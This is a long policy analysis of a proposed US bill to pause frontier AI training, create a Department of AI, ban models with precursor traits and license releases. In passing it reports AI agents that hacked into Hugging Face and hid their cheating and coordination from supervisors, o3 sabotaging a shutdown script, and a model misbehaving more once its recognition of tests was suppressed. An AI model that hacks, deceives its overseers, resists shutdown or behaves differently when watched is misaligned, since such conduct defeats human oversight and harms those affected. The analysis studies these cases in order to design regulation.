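It is also unclear whether the six traits are the whole list or only examples. If they are examples, a developer would have to guess what else a prosecutor might add, because almost anything that makes a model better, including a longer memory, "could lead to" superintelligence. The Supreme Court has struck down criminal provisions of that kind. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), it threw out part of a sentencing law that named a few violent crimes and then added any other conduct presenting "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because people could not tell what the last phrase covered. A closed list of six would be easier to defend in court.

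### Whether the bill outlaws existing models

Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill would make today's AI companies criminals. In their September press release, the sponsors claim that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list, so Schlangen reasons that if the sponsors are right about the models, the bill bans what the frontier labs have already built.

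A prosecutor would have to prove that a particular system has a particular trait, and a press release would not be enough for a conviction. The argument therefore depends on the evidence for each trait, which is stronger for some traits than for others.

Hacking is the clearest case. A lawyer would struggle to describe the July break-in at Hugging Face as anything other than circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. OpenAI's new flagship, Astra, came out weeks later and probably has the skills that the company's agents already had in July.

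The same incident is good evidence of deception. Axios reported that the agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and exchanged messages acknowledging that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. If the bill bans an ability because it is dangerous, a court would have little reason to require proof of a machine's state of mind, though a defence lawyer might object that deception requires intent.

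The label "automate" fits current AI research less well than Schlangen suggests. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI was completing 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. People still directed that work and were more closely involved in most of the rest. Narayanan distinguishes between handing a task to AI, automating the task and automating the whole process, and notes that the highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart was still at zero. The bill refers to automating "the process" of research, so Narayanan's distinction favours the companies.

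"Greatly accelerate" is harder for companies to escape. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, projects would finish in 74% of the time, a speed-up of about 1.35 times, which few people would call great. But researchers also use AI in the remaining 74%, and METR's November estimate for Anthropic was a doubling in speed, mostly because of AI. Schlangen concedes that people could debate whether a doubling counts as "greatly". It probably should, because otherwise the word would mean nothing until the process is fully automated. A company could still argue that the doubling came from thousands of copies of several models working with a very skilled staff, and that no single system had the capacity to produce it.

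Whether a system counts as self-modifying depends on what "functions" means. A coding agent that rewrites its own instructions changes how it will behave, and many agents can do this if a user lets them. Changing the model's parameters requires access to them and enough chips to retrain the model. A reading of "functions" that includes instructions would cover a lot of ordinary software built on AI.

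Resistance to shutdown also raises the question of how often a system must misbehave before it "displays" the trait. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, told OpenAI's o3 model to allow itself to be shut down, but the model sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs. Under this test, o3 had the trait if "displays" means even once, but not if it means usually.

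Schlangen's conclusion therefore holds on a literal reading, mainly because of hacking and deception. One trait is enough to ban a model, and the flagship models almost certainly have one. Unless the bill gives companies time to comply, the ban on possession would also apply from the first day to models they had trained legally beforehand, because keeping a banned model after the law takes effect would be a new offence.

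A court might still read the clause more narrowly. Judges try to interpret a law so that each part has an effect. If every capable model is illegal because it can hack or deceive, the pause would apply to almost nothing, and the Department would have few advanced systems to approve afterwards. Congress probably wouldn't create a Cabinet department with so little to license, so a judge could conclude that the list refers to stronger forms of these abilities than current models have. This argument is reasonable, but judges use it mostly when a law's wording is unclear, and "even one" trait is fairly clear, if Reason has paraphrased the clause correctly.

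Schlangen also objects that the bill punishes systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This objection is less persuasive by itself, because the law already forbids people to own certain things because of what they could do with them, including nerve gas and most new machine guns. The sponsors compare their penalties to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. But an inspector can identify a machine gun by looking at it, while an AI model's abilities depend on how someone prompts it and which tools it has. People discover some of those abilities long after training, so a company could possess a banned system for months without knowing it. In 2022, Google researchers raised the score of the company's PaLM model on a test of school mathematics from 18% to 57% just by including worked examples in the prompt.

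Roll Call reported Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI systems. That is true of the pause, but Schlangen's complaint is about the ban, which may also cover small models. The sponsors could answer more bluntly that they do mean to outlaw some existing models. A system that hacks other companies and hides it from its supervisors is close to their own description of what they want to stop. That position is coherent, and people who think the July break-in was a near miss may well share it. But it is hard to reconcile with the reassuring description of the bill as a temporary halt, because the halt would have no end date for the best models on the market.

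The ban would also give companies a reason to learn less about their models. Frontier labs currently test for deception and hacking and publish many of the results, including embarrassing ones. Under the precursor clause, a published result showing either one could be evidence of a crime. Companies might therefore test less, or have lawyers supervise the tests and keep the results confidential. If they did, the Department would start work with less information about dangerous models than the public has now.

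## How the Department would be set up and the pause lifted

The pause would end once the Department is fully staffed and has set clear rules, according to Stan's account of the sponsors' section-by-section summary. Since the government must meet both conditions, the length of the pause would depend on how fast it can build the Department and whether the people in charge want to.

### The Secretary and the other officers

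Roll Call's report and the sponsors' one-page summary describe the Department's tasks but give no list of officers, no budget and no hiring deadline. The bill text may include these details. Either way, some of the Department's structure follows from the Constitution and ordinary practice.

The president would nominate the Secretary, subject to a majority vote in the Senate, and could fire the Secretary at any time. The Senate also confirms some of a department's lower officers. The 1977 law that created the Department of Energy provided for a deputy secretary, an under secretary, a general counsel and eight assistant secretaries, among others. A similar list for the new department would require about a dozen confirmations.

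Congress could instead give the job to a commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five members with staggered terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party, so its policy tends to change slowly. A single Secretary can decide faster, which matters more than usual when an industry has to pause until the rules come out. But each new president can change the Department's safety standards. Commissions protect against that less than they used to, as Trump showed when he fired a nuclear commissioner in June 2025.

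Hiring the technical staff may be harder than finding a Secretary. According to Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, the new agency would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities "at all stages of the lifecycle", which requires people who know how to train and test such systems. Ordinary federal salaries stop a little below $200,000 a year, a fraction of what frontier labs pay. Federal ethics law also forbids employees to work on matters in which they have a financial interest, so a former OpenAI researcher would generally have to sell any shares in the company before handling a case about it. Congress can allow higher pay, as it has for the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The pause might also help recruitment a little, since some researchers at the labs would have less work.

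Congress usually creates a department in one law and funds it through separate annual laws. It made an exception for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a regulator created after the 2008 financial crisis, which gets its budget from the Federal Reserve. If the AI department depended on annual funding, a hostile majority in either chamber could withhold the money without repealing the law. The Department could not hire, and the pause would continue. But if "fully staffed" means only that every funded post is filled, a department with money for twelve people would meet the condition for lifting the pause once it had hired twelve.

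### The Advisory Board

The Advisory Board would give "independent" advice, according to the one-page summary, but neither that summary nor Roll Call's account of the September bill specifies how many members the board would have, how long they would serve or who would choose them.

A 1972 law on federal advisory committees would settle part of this, unless the bill exempts the Board. It requires such committees to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and generally to meet in public. Balance would be hard to achieve because many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that train them, own their shares or receive their grants. Without these people, the Board would lack much of the current knowledge, some of which the labs don't publish, but appointing them would let the paused companies help decide the terms on which they start again.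 Retired staff and academics who do their own testing are probably the best compromise, but there aren't many of them.

An agency can reject its advisers' advice. In November 2020, a panel of outside experts told the Food and Drug Administration that the evidence for an Alzheimer's drug, aducanumab, was inadequate. The agency approved the drug seven months later anyway, and three of the panel's members resigned. A department head can also change the advisers. In 2017, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency barred scientists who held the agency's research grants from its advisory committees, which removed several academics and made room for others.

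The Board would have more influence over the pause if the law required it to publish an opinion on the draft rules before the Department could finish them. The Secretary could still ignore the opinion, but a court reviewing the rules would expect an explanation.

### Building on the existing center

The federal government already has a small body that tests frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and has no power to stop a release.

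The sponsors' one-page summary does not mention the center. Moving it into the Department would give the Department experienced testers from the first day. If it stayed at Commerce, the two bodies would compete for the same few specialists, and a company might face two sets of tests.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would start from the center. His discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), is dated 2 June and also lists Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, as a sponsor. The section-by-section summary on Trahan's website puts the center in the draft's first part, which covers frontier AI governance. That part defines terms including "independent verification organization", presumably an outside body that would check developers' safety work.

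Using an existing center saves most of the start-up time. But it also leaves AI safety with a department whose main job is to promote American business, and the center's renaming in 2025 shows how easily an administration can change its purpose. A new Cabinet department would have its own Secretary, who could argue with the Commerce Secretary as an equal, and only Congress could abolish it.

Another House bill, H.R. 9323, would also create a department. It reached the House on 15 June 2026 and had no cosponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics's *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The department's name suggests a wider remit than AI. Such a department could absorb existing federal technology programmes and their staff, which would help it open quickly, but AI safety would then be one concern among several.

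That stated purpose does not tie the department's opening to a halt in AI development, so companies would carry on as before even if the department opened two years late. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, however, each month of delay in setting up the department would add a month to the pause.

### What exactly has to happen

The published descriptions of the exit differ.

| Source | The Department must be | It must have |
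|---|---|---|
| One-page summary, 3 September | "up and running" | "clear rules and model review processes" |
| Press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 3 September | not mentioned | "established safety rules" |
| Section-by-section summary, 23 September, as Stan reports it | fully staffed | set clear rules |
| Bill of 23 September, as Roll Call reports it | established | issued AI safety rules |

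The September summary is the best guide of these, since it describes the bill that Sanders and Casar actually introduced.

"Fully staffed" is a much stricter condition than "up and running", and taken literally it is close to impossible. Suppose the Department has 500 jobs, one employee in ten leaves each year, and replacing each one takes 100 days, roughly the usual time for a federal hire. The average number of empty posts is then:

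500 × 0.1 × (100 ÷ 365) ≈ 14

The Department would always have 14 vacancies, even if its leaders were trying to fill them. A judge would probably read the phrase to mean that the Department has enough staff to do its work, or that its senior officers are in place. Congress could avoid the dispute by naming the posts that must be filled, or by requiring a share of them, such as 80%.

The word "clear" has the opposite weakness, since a rule could be clear and only require developers to email the Department once before each training run. Roll Call reports that the rules would have to cover development plans and final approval before public release, so that email rule would not be enough. The Department would still have a lot of freedom to decide how strict the approval had to be. In the one-page summary, the rules had to "ensure safe and secure development and deployment of AI". If the full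 text keeps that purpose, a court could hold the Department to it.

Somebody also has to decide that the conditions are met, and none of the four descriptions specifies who. When Congress repealed the ban on openly gay people serving in the armed forces in December 2010, it kept the ban in place until the president, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had all certified that the forces were ready. They did so in July 2011, and the ban ended 60 days later, on a date known in advance.

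Without such a clause, each company would have to judge for itself whether the Department was fully staffed, and its managers could face prison if they were wrong. Most companies would wait for the Secretary to announce the end of the pause. In practice, that announcement would end the pause, although the law had given the Secretary no power to do so.

The descriptions also contain no deadline for the Department and no date on which the pause would end automatically. By contrast, an open letter of March 2023, which Sanders quotes in his data-center bill, asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for "at least 6 months". A fixed period lets companies plan, and officials can't prolong it through neglect. But it ends even if nobody has written any rules, so anyone who wants to avoid rules only has to wait. The sponsors' approach removes that incentive, but the pause might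 last for many years because of incompetence. A long time limit, say four years with an option for Congress to renew, would reduce that risk.

### What courts and Congress could do about a delay

Federal courts can order an agency to take a step the law requires if the agency has delayed unreasonably. In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency agreed to revise its limits for lead in household dust, and then did very little. Eight years later a federal appeals court ordered it to propose a rule within 90 days. Judges act faster when the law contains a deadline, because they don't have to decide how long is too long. A paused company could easily show that the delay was hurting it.

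That remedy works for the rules but not for the staff, because no court can make a president nominate a Secretary or the Senate vote.

Congress could end the pause at any time with a new law, which would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. It could also lengthen the pause by accident. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can cancel a recent regulation by a simple majority in both chambers if the president agrees, and the agency may not then issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless a later law allows it. In March 2001, Congress used this power to cancel a rule on repetitive-strain injuries at work that the Labor Department had taken about ten years to produce and has never replaced.

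If Congress cancelled the AI safety rules this way, the Department would have no rules, and the 1996 law would forbid it to write similar ones. Ending the pause might then require another act of Congress. Cancellation is most likely after an election, when a new president and Congress can cancel rules that the previous administration finished in its last months. The bill could prevent this by exempting the Department's first set of rules from the 1996 law.

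### How long new departments take

Two large departments opened very quickly. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau isn't a department, but it may be the better guide.

| Body | Law signed | Opened | Staff at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | 4 August 1977 | 1 October 1977 | Mostly from existing energy agencies |
| Department of Homeland Security | 25 November 2002 | 24 January 2003; most agencies joined on 1 March | From 22 existing agencies |
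| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | 21 July 2010 | 21 July 2011 | Transfers from bank regulators and new recruits |

The Department of Energy took 58 days to set up, and Homeland Security took 60. Both mainly put existing offices under a new head. Border inspectors from the Treasury, for example, kept doing the same work at Homeland Security. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have far less to inherit, so the bureau's twelve months look more realistic.

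The bureau also opened without a director, because 44 Republican senators had promised in May 2011 to block any nominee until Congress changed the bureau's structure. President Obama appointed Richard Cordray in January 2012 while most senators were away, but the Senate did not confirm him until July 2013, almost three years after the law was enacted. If the AI bill required a confirmed Secretary, a Senate majority could keep every frontier lab in the country paused by refusing to vote on a nominee.

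### How long rules take

An agency drafts a proposal, publishes it, collects public comments, answers the important ones and publishes a final rule. The rule usually takes effect at least 30 days later, or at least 60 if it has large economic effects. The White House reviews a major rule twice, before the proposal is published and before the final version is, and each review may take up to 90 days, or longer with extensions.

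In 2009, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 16 significant rules and found that they took about four years on average to complete. The quickest took about one year and the slowest nearly fourteen. In 2012, it found that federal workplace safety standards issued since 1981 had taken more than seven years on average. Both figures are imperfect guides to how long AI rules would take, and the first comes from a small sample, but the Department would be writing rules on a harder subject than most, with no earlier rules to copy.

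Congress can speed up rulemaking. On the day President Bush signed the Homeland Security law, he also signed a port security law that let the Coast Guard issue temporary rules without the usual public comment period. The Coast Guard published them about seven months later, on 1 July 2003, and the final rules in October. However, it had run port security for decades and knew roughly what rules it wanted.

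### An illustration of the pause's length

The Department could recruit while it writes the rules, so the two periods overlap:

length of the pause = the longer of (time to fill the posts) and (time to open + time to write the rules)

The figures below are an illustration based on the precedents, and not a forecast.

| | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Time to open | 2 months, like Homeland Security | 12 months, like the consumer bureau |
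| Time to write the rules | 12 months, the quickest in the 2009 study | 48 months, the average in that study |
| Time to fill the posts | 12 months, an assumption | 36 months, like the bureau's wait for a confirmed director |
| Length of the pause | 14 months | 60 months |

If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the pause would last until September 2028 in the fast case and until July 2032 in the slow one. Most of the difference comes from rulemaking. Even with a department that opened in two months, the pause would last more than four years if the rules took the average time.

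In the slow case, efficiency gains would undo much of the pause's effect. If researchers kept halving the compute needed for a given result every eight months, as they did on average from 2012 to 2023, a developer would need about 30% of today's compute after 14 months and about 0.6% after five years. A model that takes 10^27 operations today would then take about 6 × 10^24, which is below the 10^25 threshold. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, since nobody could try new methods at full scale, but it would have to be much slower to keep the threshold meaningful until 2032.

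Sponsors who want a short pause could give the Department temporary power to issue rules without public comment, as Congress did for the Coast Guard. The first rules would be worse without that input, and the Department would still have few people able to tell which parts were bad.

### A president who opposes the rules

President Trump will be in office until January 2029, so an early version of the law would have to work under him. He would have at least three ways to defeat it.

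The president could leave the Department empty, as has happened to smaller bodies. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, had too few members to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022, mostly because the Senate had not confirmed anyone. But an empty department would prolong the pause, which a president who thinks the country is in a race for superintelligence has no reason to want. The risk of neglect comes mainly from a president who supports the pause or has other priorities.

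Filling the Department quickly and writing lax rules would serve Trump better. He could nominate someone from the industry, have a short set of rules drafted in a few months and declare the pause over. The Senate, which will have a Democratic majority from January, could refuse to confirm the nominee. But Trump has often relied on acting officials, and said in 2019 that they give him "more flexibility". The law on temporary appointments applies when an officer "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable to perform" the job, which doesn't obviously cover a post that nobody has held. The bill should settle whether he could appoint an acting Secretary, and whether that person would count towards full staffing.

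The third way is to leave the pause in law but not enforce it. A law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it took effect on 19 January 2025. The next day Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he extended that order through the year while the app kept running. He could do the same for AI training. Labs that relied on his promise would take some risk, since prosecutors usually have five years to bring a federal charge and the next administration might bring one. TikTok's partners took a similar risk, with potential fines in the billions of dollars.

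The sponsors' design protects reasonably well against delay, because delay hurts the companies that would normally ask for it, but it protects much less against weak rules. Under most regulation, a weak rule leaves things roughly as they were. Under this bill, it would also lift the pause, allowing companies to start very large training runs with the department's advance approval.

The best defence is probably to put minimum requirements in the statute: which dangers a developer must test for, who may do the testing, and what result prevents approval. Congress would then have to make some of the technical decisions that the sponsors want to leave to experts.

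### Lawsuits against the rules

A company that sues over a new regulation usually benefits from a slow case, because it can often carry on as before. Under the pause, a frontier lab would be paying idle staff during the case. Labs would therefore have less reason than usual to challenge the whole set of rules, though one might challenge a single requirement and ask the court to leave the rest in place.

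Campaigners who consider the rules too weak would have an incentive to sue, because a successful suit could bring the pause back. But they would first have to show that the rules threatened them with a particular injury, and federal courts are reluctant to hear complaints about a danger that everyone shares. A state government or a rival company might have a better chance of being heard.

If a suit succeeded, it would be unclear whether the pause still applied. Suppose the Department finishes its rules in 2029, the pause ends, several labs begin training, and a court strikes the rules down in 2030. On one reading, the pause is over for good because the Department did set clear rules. On another, the struck-down rules never had legal force, so the condition for ending the pause was never met and the labs have to stop in the middle of their training runs. Both readings fit the wording that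 Stan reports.

A suspended rule raises the same problem. The SEC adopted rules on climate disclosure in March 2024, suspended them a month later because of lawsuits, and stopped defending them in court in March 2025. The rules still existed, but no company had to follow them. It would be strange to let training resume under AI rules that were suspended in the same way. The bill could say that the pause ends only when the rules take effect and returns if a court strikes them down, with time for companies to wind down work already under way. This would remove most of the uncertainty, though investors might hesitate to fund a training run that a judge could interrupt.

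### How the data-center bill would end its moratorium

Sanders gave the last word to Congress in his March 2026 data-center bill. Its moratorium, which also covers upgrades to existing AI data centers, would last until Congress had passed one or more laws that met three demands, according to the bill's official text:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release
- the economic gains of AI go to workers as well as to the owners of technology companies
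- new data centers don't raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive government subsidies, and the communities affected can reject them, among other conditions

One of the laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium, which would otherwise stay in place even if the laws met every other requirement.

Under this design, no president could end the moratorium with a weak rule or prolong it by leaving jobs empty. Enforcement could also begin immediately, because the existing Secretary of Energy would be in charge of it, with power to issue subpoenas and conduct inspections. The September bill's pause would begin before the department it creates existed. Unless the text gives another agency the job, no inspectors would be looking for secret training runs in the first months, although prosecutors could punish any that were discovered.

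The March exit is weak because it depends on Congress, where 41 senators could use the Senate's 60-vote rule to keep the moratorium going indefinitely. The three demands also wouldn't bind a later Congress, which can repeal any earlier law and could end the moratorium in one sentence without meeting any of them.

If both bills passed, the September bill would supply the review and approval that the first demand calls for, but it would apparently do nothing about electricity bills or sharing the wealth from AI. So the pause on training could end while the ban on new data centers continued, and labs would have to run their new models in the data centers they already had.

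Trade law offers a way to combine the two exits. Under fast track, the president negotiates an agreement and Congress must vote on it by a deadline, without amendments or the Senate's 60-vote requirement. The Department could similarly certify that it was ready and send its rules to Congress for a vote on the same terms, and the pause would end only if both chambers approved. A president who wanted lax rules would need a majority to vote for them in public, and a minority of senators could not block good ones. This procedure would add a few months to either case in the illustration above.

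## Charters, development plans and approval before release

After the pause, companies could again train models above the 10^25 threshold, but they would need to obtain a charter from the Department, submit a plan before development and receive final approval before public release. Stan and Roll Call mention no deadlines, conditions or appeal procedure for these steps. If the bill doesn't specify them, they would have to come from the Department's rules and general administrative law.

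Suppose a start-up called Tamarack, with 200 employees, wants to train a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25

The run would take about 70 days on 10,000 rented chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second. At two dollars per chip-hour, it would cost about $33 million.

### Getting a charter

Tamarack would need a charter to work on advanced AI at all, and a separate approval for each model it wanted to release. The charter is similar to the one a national bank needs from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal regulator. The Office reviews the founders' competence, capital and business plan, and usually aims to decide within 120 days. Its examiners can then inspect the bank, but they don't approve each loan.

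If the Department revoked the charter, Tamarack would have to stop all its advanced work immediately. Unlike a company subject to the "corporate death penalty", it would still exist and could keep selling models below the threshold.

The obvious conditions for a charter are protecting the model's parameters from theft, reporting accidents quickly and naming an executive responsible for safety. But a charter can also include conditions that have little to do with safety. Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act of 2018 would have required companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to get a federal charter and let workers elect at least 40% of their directors. Sanders proposed 45% in his campaign the following year. Similar conditions for AI companies would fit his politics, although no published account of the bill includes them.

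The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 gives Tamarack some protection even if the bill has no appeal procedure of its own, because the Act's definition of a licence expressly includes a charter. An agency must decide on an application within a "reasonable time" and give its grounds for a refusal. Before revoking a licence, it normally has to send written notice and allow the company to fix the problem. It can skip those steps if the violation was wilful or if public safety requires it, and the Department would probably invoke public safety often.

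Tamarack could also take a refusal to court. Judges overturn arbitrary agency decisions, but they rarely second-guess technical predictions. In a 1983 nuclear case, the Supreme Court held that courts should defer most when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". So Tamarack would probably lose an argument about whether its model was dangerous. It would have a better chance if the Department had ignored its evidence or had approved a rival's nearly identical model.

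### The plan before training

Under the rules Roll Call describes, Tamarack would "submit" its plan to the Department, but it is unclear whether the Department could reject it. The phrase "final approval" suggests an earlier approval, but "final" may just mean the last step.

Existing law offers two ways to handle this. A drug company that wants to test a new drug on people sends its plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and can start after 30 days unless the agency objects. A company that wants to build a nuclear reactor must wait for permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), however long that takes. The 30-day rule would protect Tamarack from delays at the Department, but if the Department were short of staff, the 30 days might pass without anyone reading the plan.

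A useful plan would cover the size of the run, the training data, the location of the chips and protection against theft. It would also commit the company to test the model at fixed points during training and to stop if a test revealed a listed danger. Otherwise, a company that found something alarming two-thirds of the way through would already have spent $22 million and would be tempted to finish.

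A developer could not reliably predict in its plan what the tests would find. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final accuracy at guessing the next word from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, but it reported that some abilities were still hard to predict. On one reasoning task, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone approving a plan would therefore be approving the developer's precautions with only a rough idea of what the model would be able to do.

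### Monitoring during and after training

According to the one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, the new agency would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities throughout their lifecycle. For Tamarack, this would mean monitoring the training run, any use of the model inside the company, the public release and later updates.

Neither the summary nor the press accounts of the September text mention access to parameters, training data or staff. How much the Department could learn would depend on this access. An inspector who can only chat with a model sees the behaviour that its developer has trained it to show. With the parameters, the inspector can train the model further to find out whether it has abilities that it normally refuses to use, and can study its internal workings. When Anthropic studied the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed the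 patterns associated with recognising a test, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more often.

Access to computer logs and employees matters because a company's reports may come too late. By the sponsors' account, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents were doing in July, so an inspector who relied on its reports would have learned nothing sooner. The NRC keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, and the Department could do the same at the few largest labs. It would be safer for inspectors to examine model parameters on the company's premises than for the government to collect copies, because a collection of every frontier model would be a major target for spies.

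Monitoring is also the only one of these steps that could have caught the July incident as it happened. The agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, so a rule about public release would not have applied to them. A lab can use an unreleased model for months to write code and do research. If the bill requires approval only before public release, the Department would depend on monitoring during those months.

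### Final approval

If Tamarack finished its training run and applied for approval, the Department would need a standard to judge the model by. The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, such as lowering blood pressure in adults, and weighs the benefits against the risks for those patients. A general-purpose model has no stated use, and its developer doesn't know in advance what each customer will ask for. The same model may help one customer with tax returns and another with malware.

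The Department would at least have to check for the precursor characteristics, since a model with one of them would be illegal anyway. According to Roll Call, one is the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which means giving real help to someone trying to make such a weapon. Testers can measure uplift by giving similar tasks to two groups of people, one with the model and one with only the internet, and comparing the results. They have to use harmless substitutes for the real weapon and decide how much of a difference is too much.

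A positive result would also be evidence against Tamarack, so the bill would work better if it protected developers who found a dangerous ability, reported it promptly and locked the model away. Aviation has had a similar arrangement since the 1970s. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it to a confidential NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

The approval process also has to cover updates. Companies often change their models every few weeks, and a full review of each change would delay all of them, including safety fixes. The FDA had the same problem with medical devices that use AI. It now lets a manufacturer describe future changes and the tests it will run on them in its original application, then make those changes without applying again. The Department could allow this for routine corrections and still require a new review when further training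 used a large amount of compute.

A refused developer could retrain the model and reapply, or go to court. This would be more orderly than what happened to Anthropic in 2026. On 12 June, the Trump administration used its export-control powers to forbid the company to give foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, because of concerns about hacking. The Institute for Law & AI says this was in practice an order to withdraw the model from the public entirely, and calls the new arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Like many commentators, it concludes that Congress urgently needs to pass a framework for the national security risks of the most advanced systems. That framework need not be the Sanders–Casar bill, but the episode weakens the argument that companies are free of licensing now. The government took a frontier model off the market without a published safety standard that the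 company could have tried to meet.

### Open models, foreign companies, universities and the government

Publishing a model's parameters for anyone to download is a public release on an ordinary reading, so Tamarack would presumably need approval for that too. The review would have to be stricter, because nobody can recall a downloaded model and users can train its safeguards away. Before OpenAI published the parameters of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, then tested it. The Department could require developers to do the same for every open model.

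Foreign companies would need a charter to sell advanced AI in the United States if the bill covers any company that "builds or sells" it, as Stan puts it. A Chinese developer that released its model's parameters for free would be harder to regulate, because it would neither build nor sell the model in the United States. The Department could more easily act against American companies that host the model for customers.

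Stan's phrase also refers to companies, so it is unclear whether universities would need a charter. The permanent ban applies to any "person", according to Reason, and in federal law that word usually includes a university. If the charter requirement is narrower, a frontier lab could pay a university to do a training run that the lab had no charter for. Nuclear law has a sensible compromise, in which universities need NRC licences for their research reactors but Congress told the commission to impose only the minimum regulation necessary on them.

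Government projects are more likely to escape these requirements. Courts presume that "person" excludes the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't license the Navy's reactors. The military could argue for the same treatment of its AI. But the Navy has had a strict internal safety organisation for its reactors since the 1950s, and no equivalent exists for frontier models.

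### Drugs and reactors

The FDA and the NRC both require permission before a company can sell or operate something dangerous, and both have done so for decades.

| | New drugs | Nuclear reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Benefits outweigh risks for a stated use | Adequate protection of public health and safety |
| Before work starts | 30-day wait before human trials | Permission to build |
| Time for the main review | About a year, or eight months for priority drugs | Nearly four years for the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia |
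| Cost to the applicant | A fee of about $4.7 million in 2026; about $1 billion for development, including failures | More than $500 million for NuScale to prepare one design for review |

The FDA's review is a small part of a drug's development. Clinical trials usually take six years or more, and about nine in ten drugs that enter them never reach the market. Most of the money is spent on producing evidence, and the FDA's fee is small by comparison. AI developers can produce evidence much faster because they can run thousands of tests on a model overnight.

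A reactor's initial licence lasts 40 years, so a four-year review delays the investment by a tenth of its licensed life. If Tamarack's model stays competitive for a year after training, a four-month review takes up a third of that time, and a review as long as the FDA's takes up all of it. The Department would need to finish its reviews in weeks. In May 2025, President Trump ordered even the NRC to speed up, giving it 18 months to decide on new reactors.

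Drugs are a better comparison in one respect, because regulators approve many of them without fully understanding how they work. They rely on trials, much as an AI regulator would have to rely on tests. But trials can miss serious side effects. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999, and Merck withdrew it in September 2004, after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. About 20 million Americans had taken it by then. This is a good argument for continuing to monitor AI models after approval, since approval can't guarantee that they are safe.

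### Testing without a right to refuse

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, would have the Energy Department, which already runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and some of the world's fastest supercomputers, run an evaluation programme for AI models. Developers would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and parameters on request. They could not deploy a model without doing so, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

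Tamarack's planned model would be exempt, because the bill's threshold is 10^26 operations. According to CongressDocket, an unofficial site that summarises bills, the Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it. This is better than a number that can be changed only by a new law, though it still depends on Congress finding time for a vote.

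The programme would look for the risk of an "adverse AI incident". According to CongressDocket's summary, this covers loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, weaponisation by an adversary, "scheming behavior" and a significant erosion of civil liberties or markets. A laboratory can test for the first few, at least in part, but it is hard to imagine how it would test for the erosion of civil liberties.

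S. 2938 defines deployment as giving someone access to the system outside the developer's custody, and the text on congress.wiki explicitly includes open-source releases. Use inside the company would not count, so S. 2938 has the same gap as an approval requirement limited to public release.

The main difference from the Sanders–Casar bill is that a company would have to take the tests but would not have to pass them. The Energy Department would write a report on the results, and the developer could release its model immediately even if the report found it likely to cause a disaster. Few companies would want to defend such a release in court, however, and the government would know about the danger beforehand. The programme would also provide experience with testing before Congress decided what a passing result should be. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according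 to Quiver Quantitative.

S. 2938 lets every model through, which wastes the tests if they are good enough to separate safe models from dangerous ones. If they aren't, the Department would grant or refuse permission under the Sanders–Casar bill based on tests that can't support the decision.

### What tests can establish

Tests are better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than at showing that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a well-defended practice network can hack, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or an extra tool.

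Rare failures are also hard to rule out. If a model fails with probability p in each conversation, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% gives an upper limit on the failure rate that testers can still not exclude:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Suppose Tamarack's model passes 30,000 tests without a serious failure. The real failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000. If the public has 100 million conversations a day with the model, that allows up to 10,000 serious failures a day. To be reasonably sure of fewer than one a day, the testers would need 300 million clean results, equal to three days of public use. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the tests resemble real use, while criminals will search for requests that the testers did not think of.

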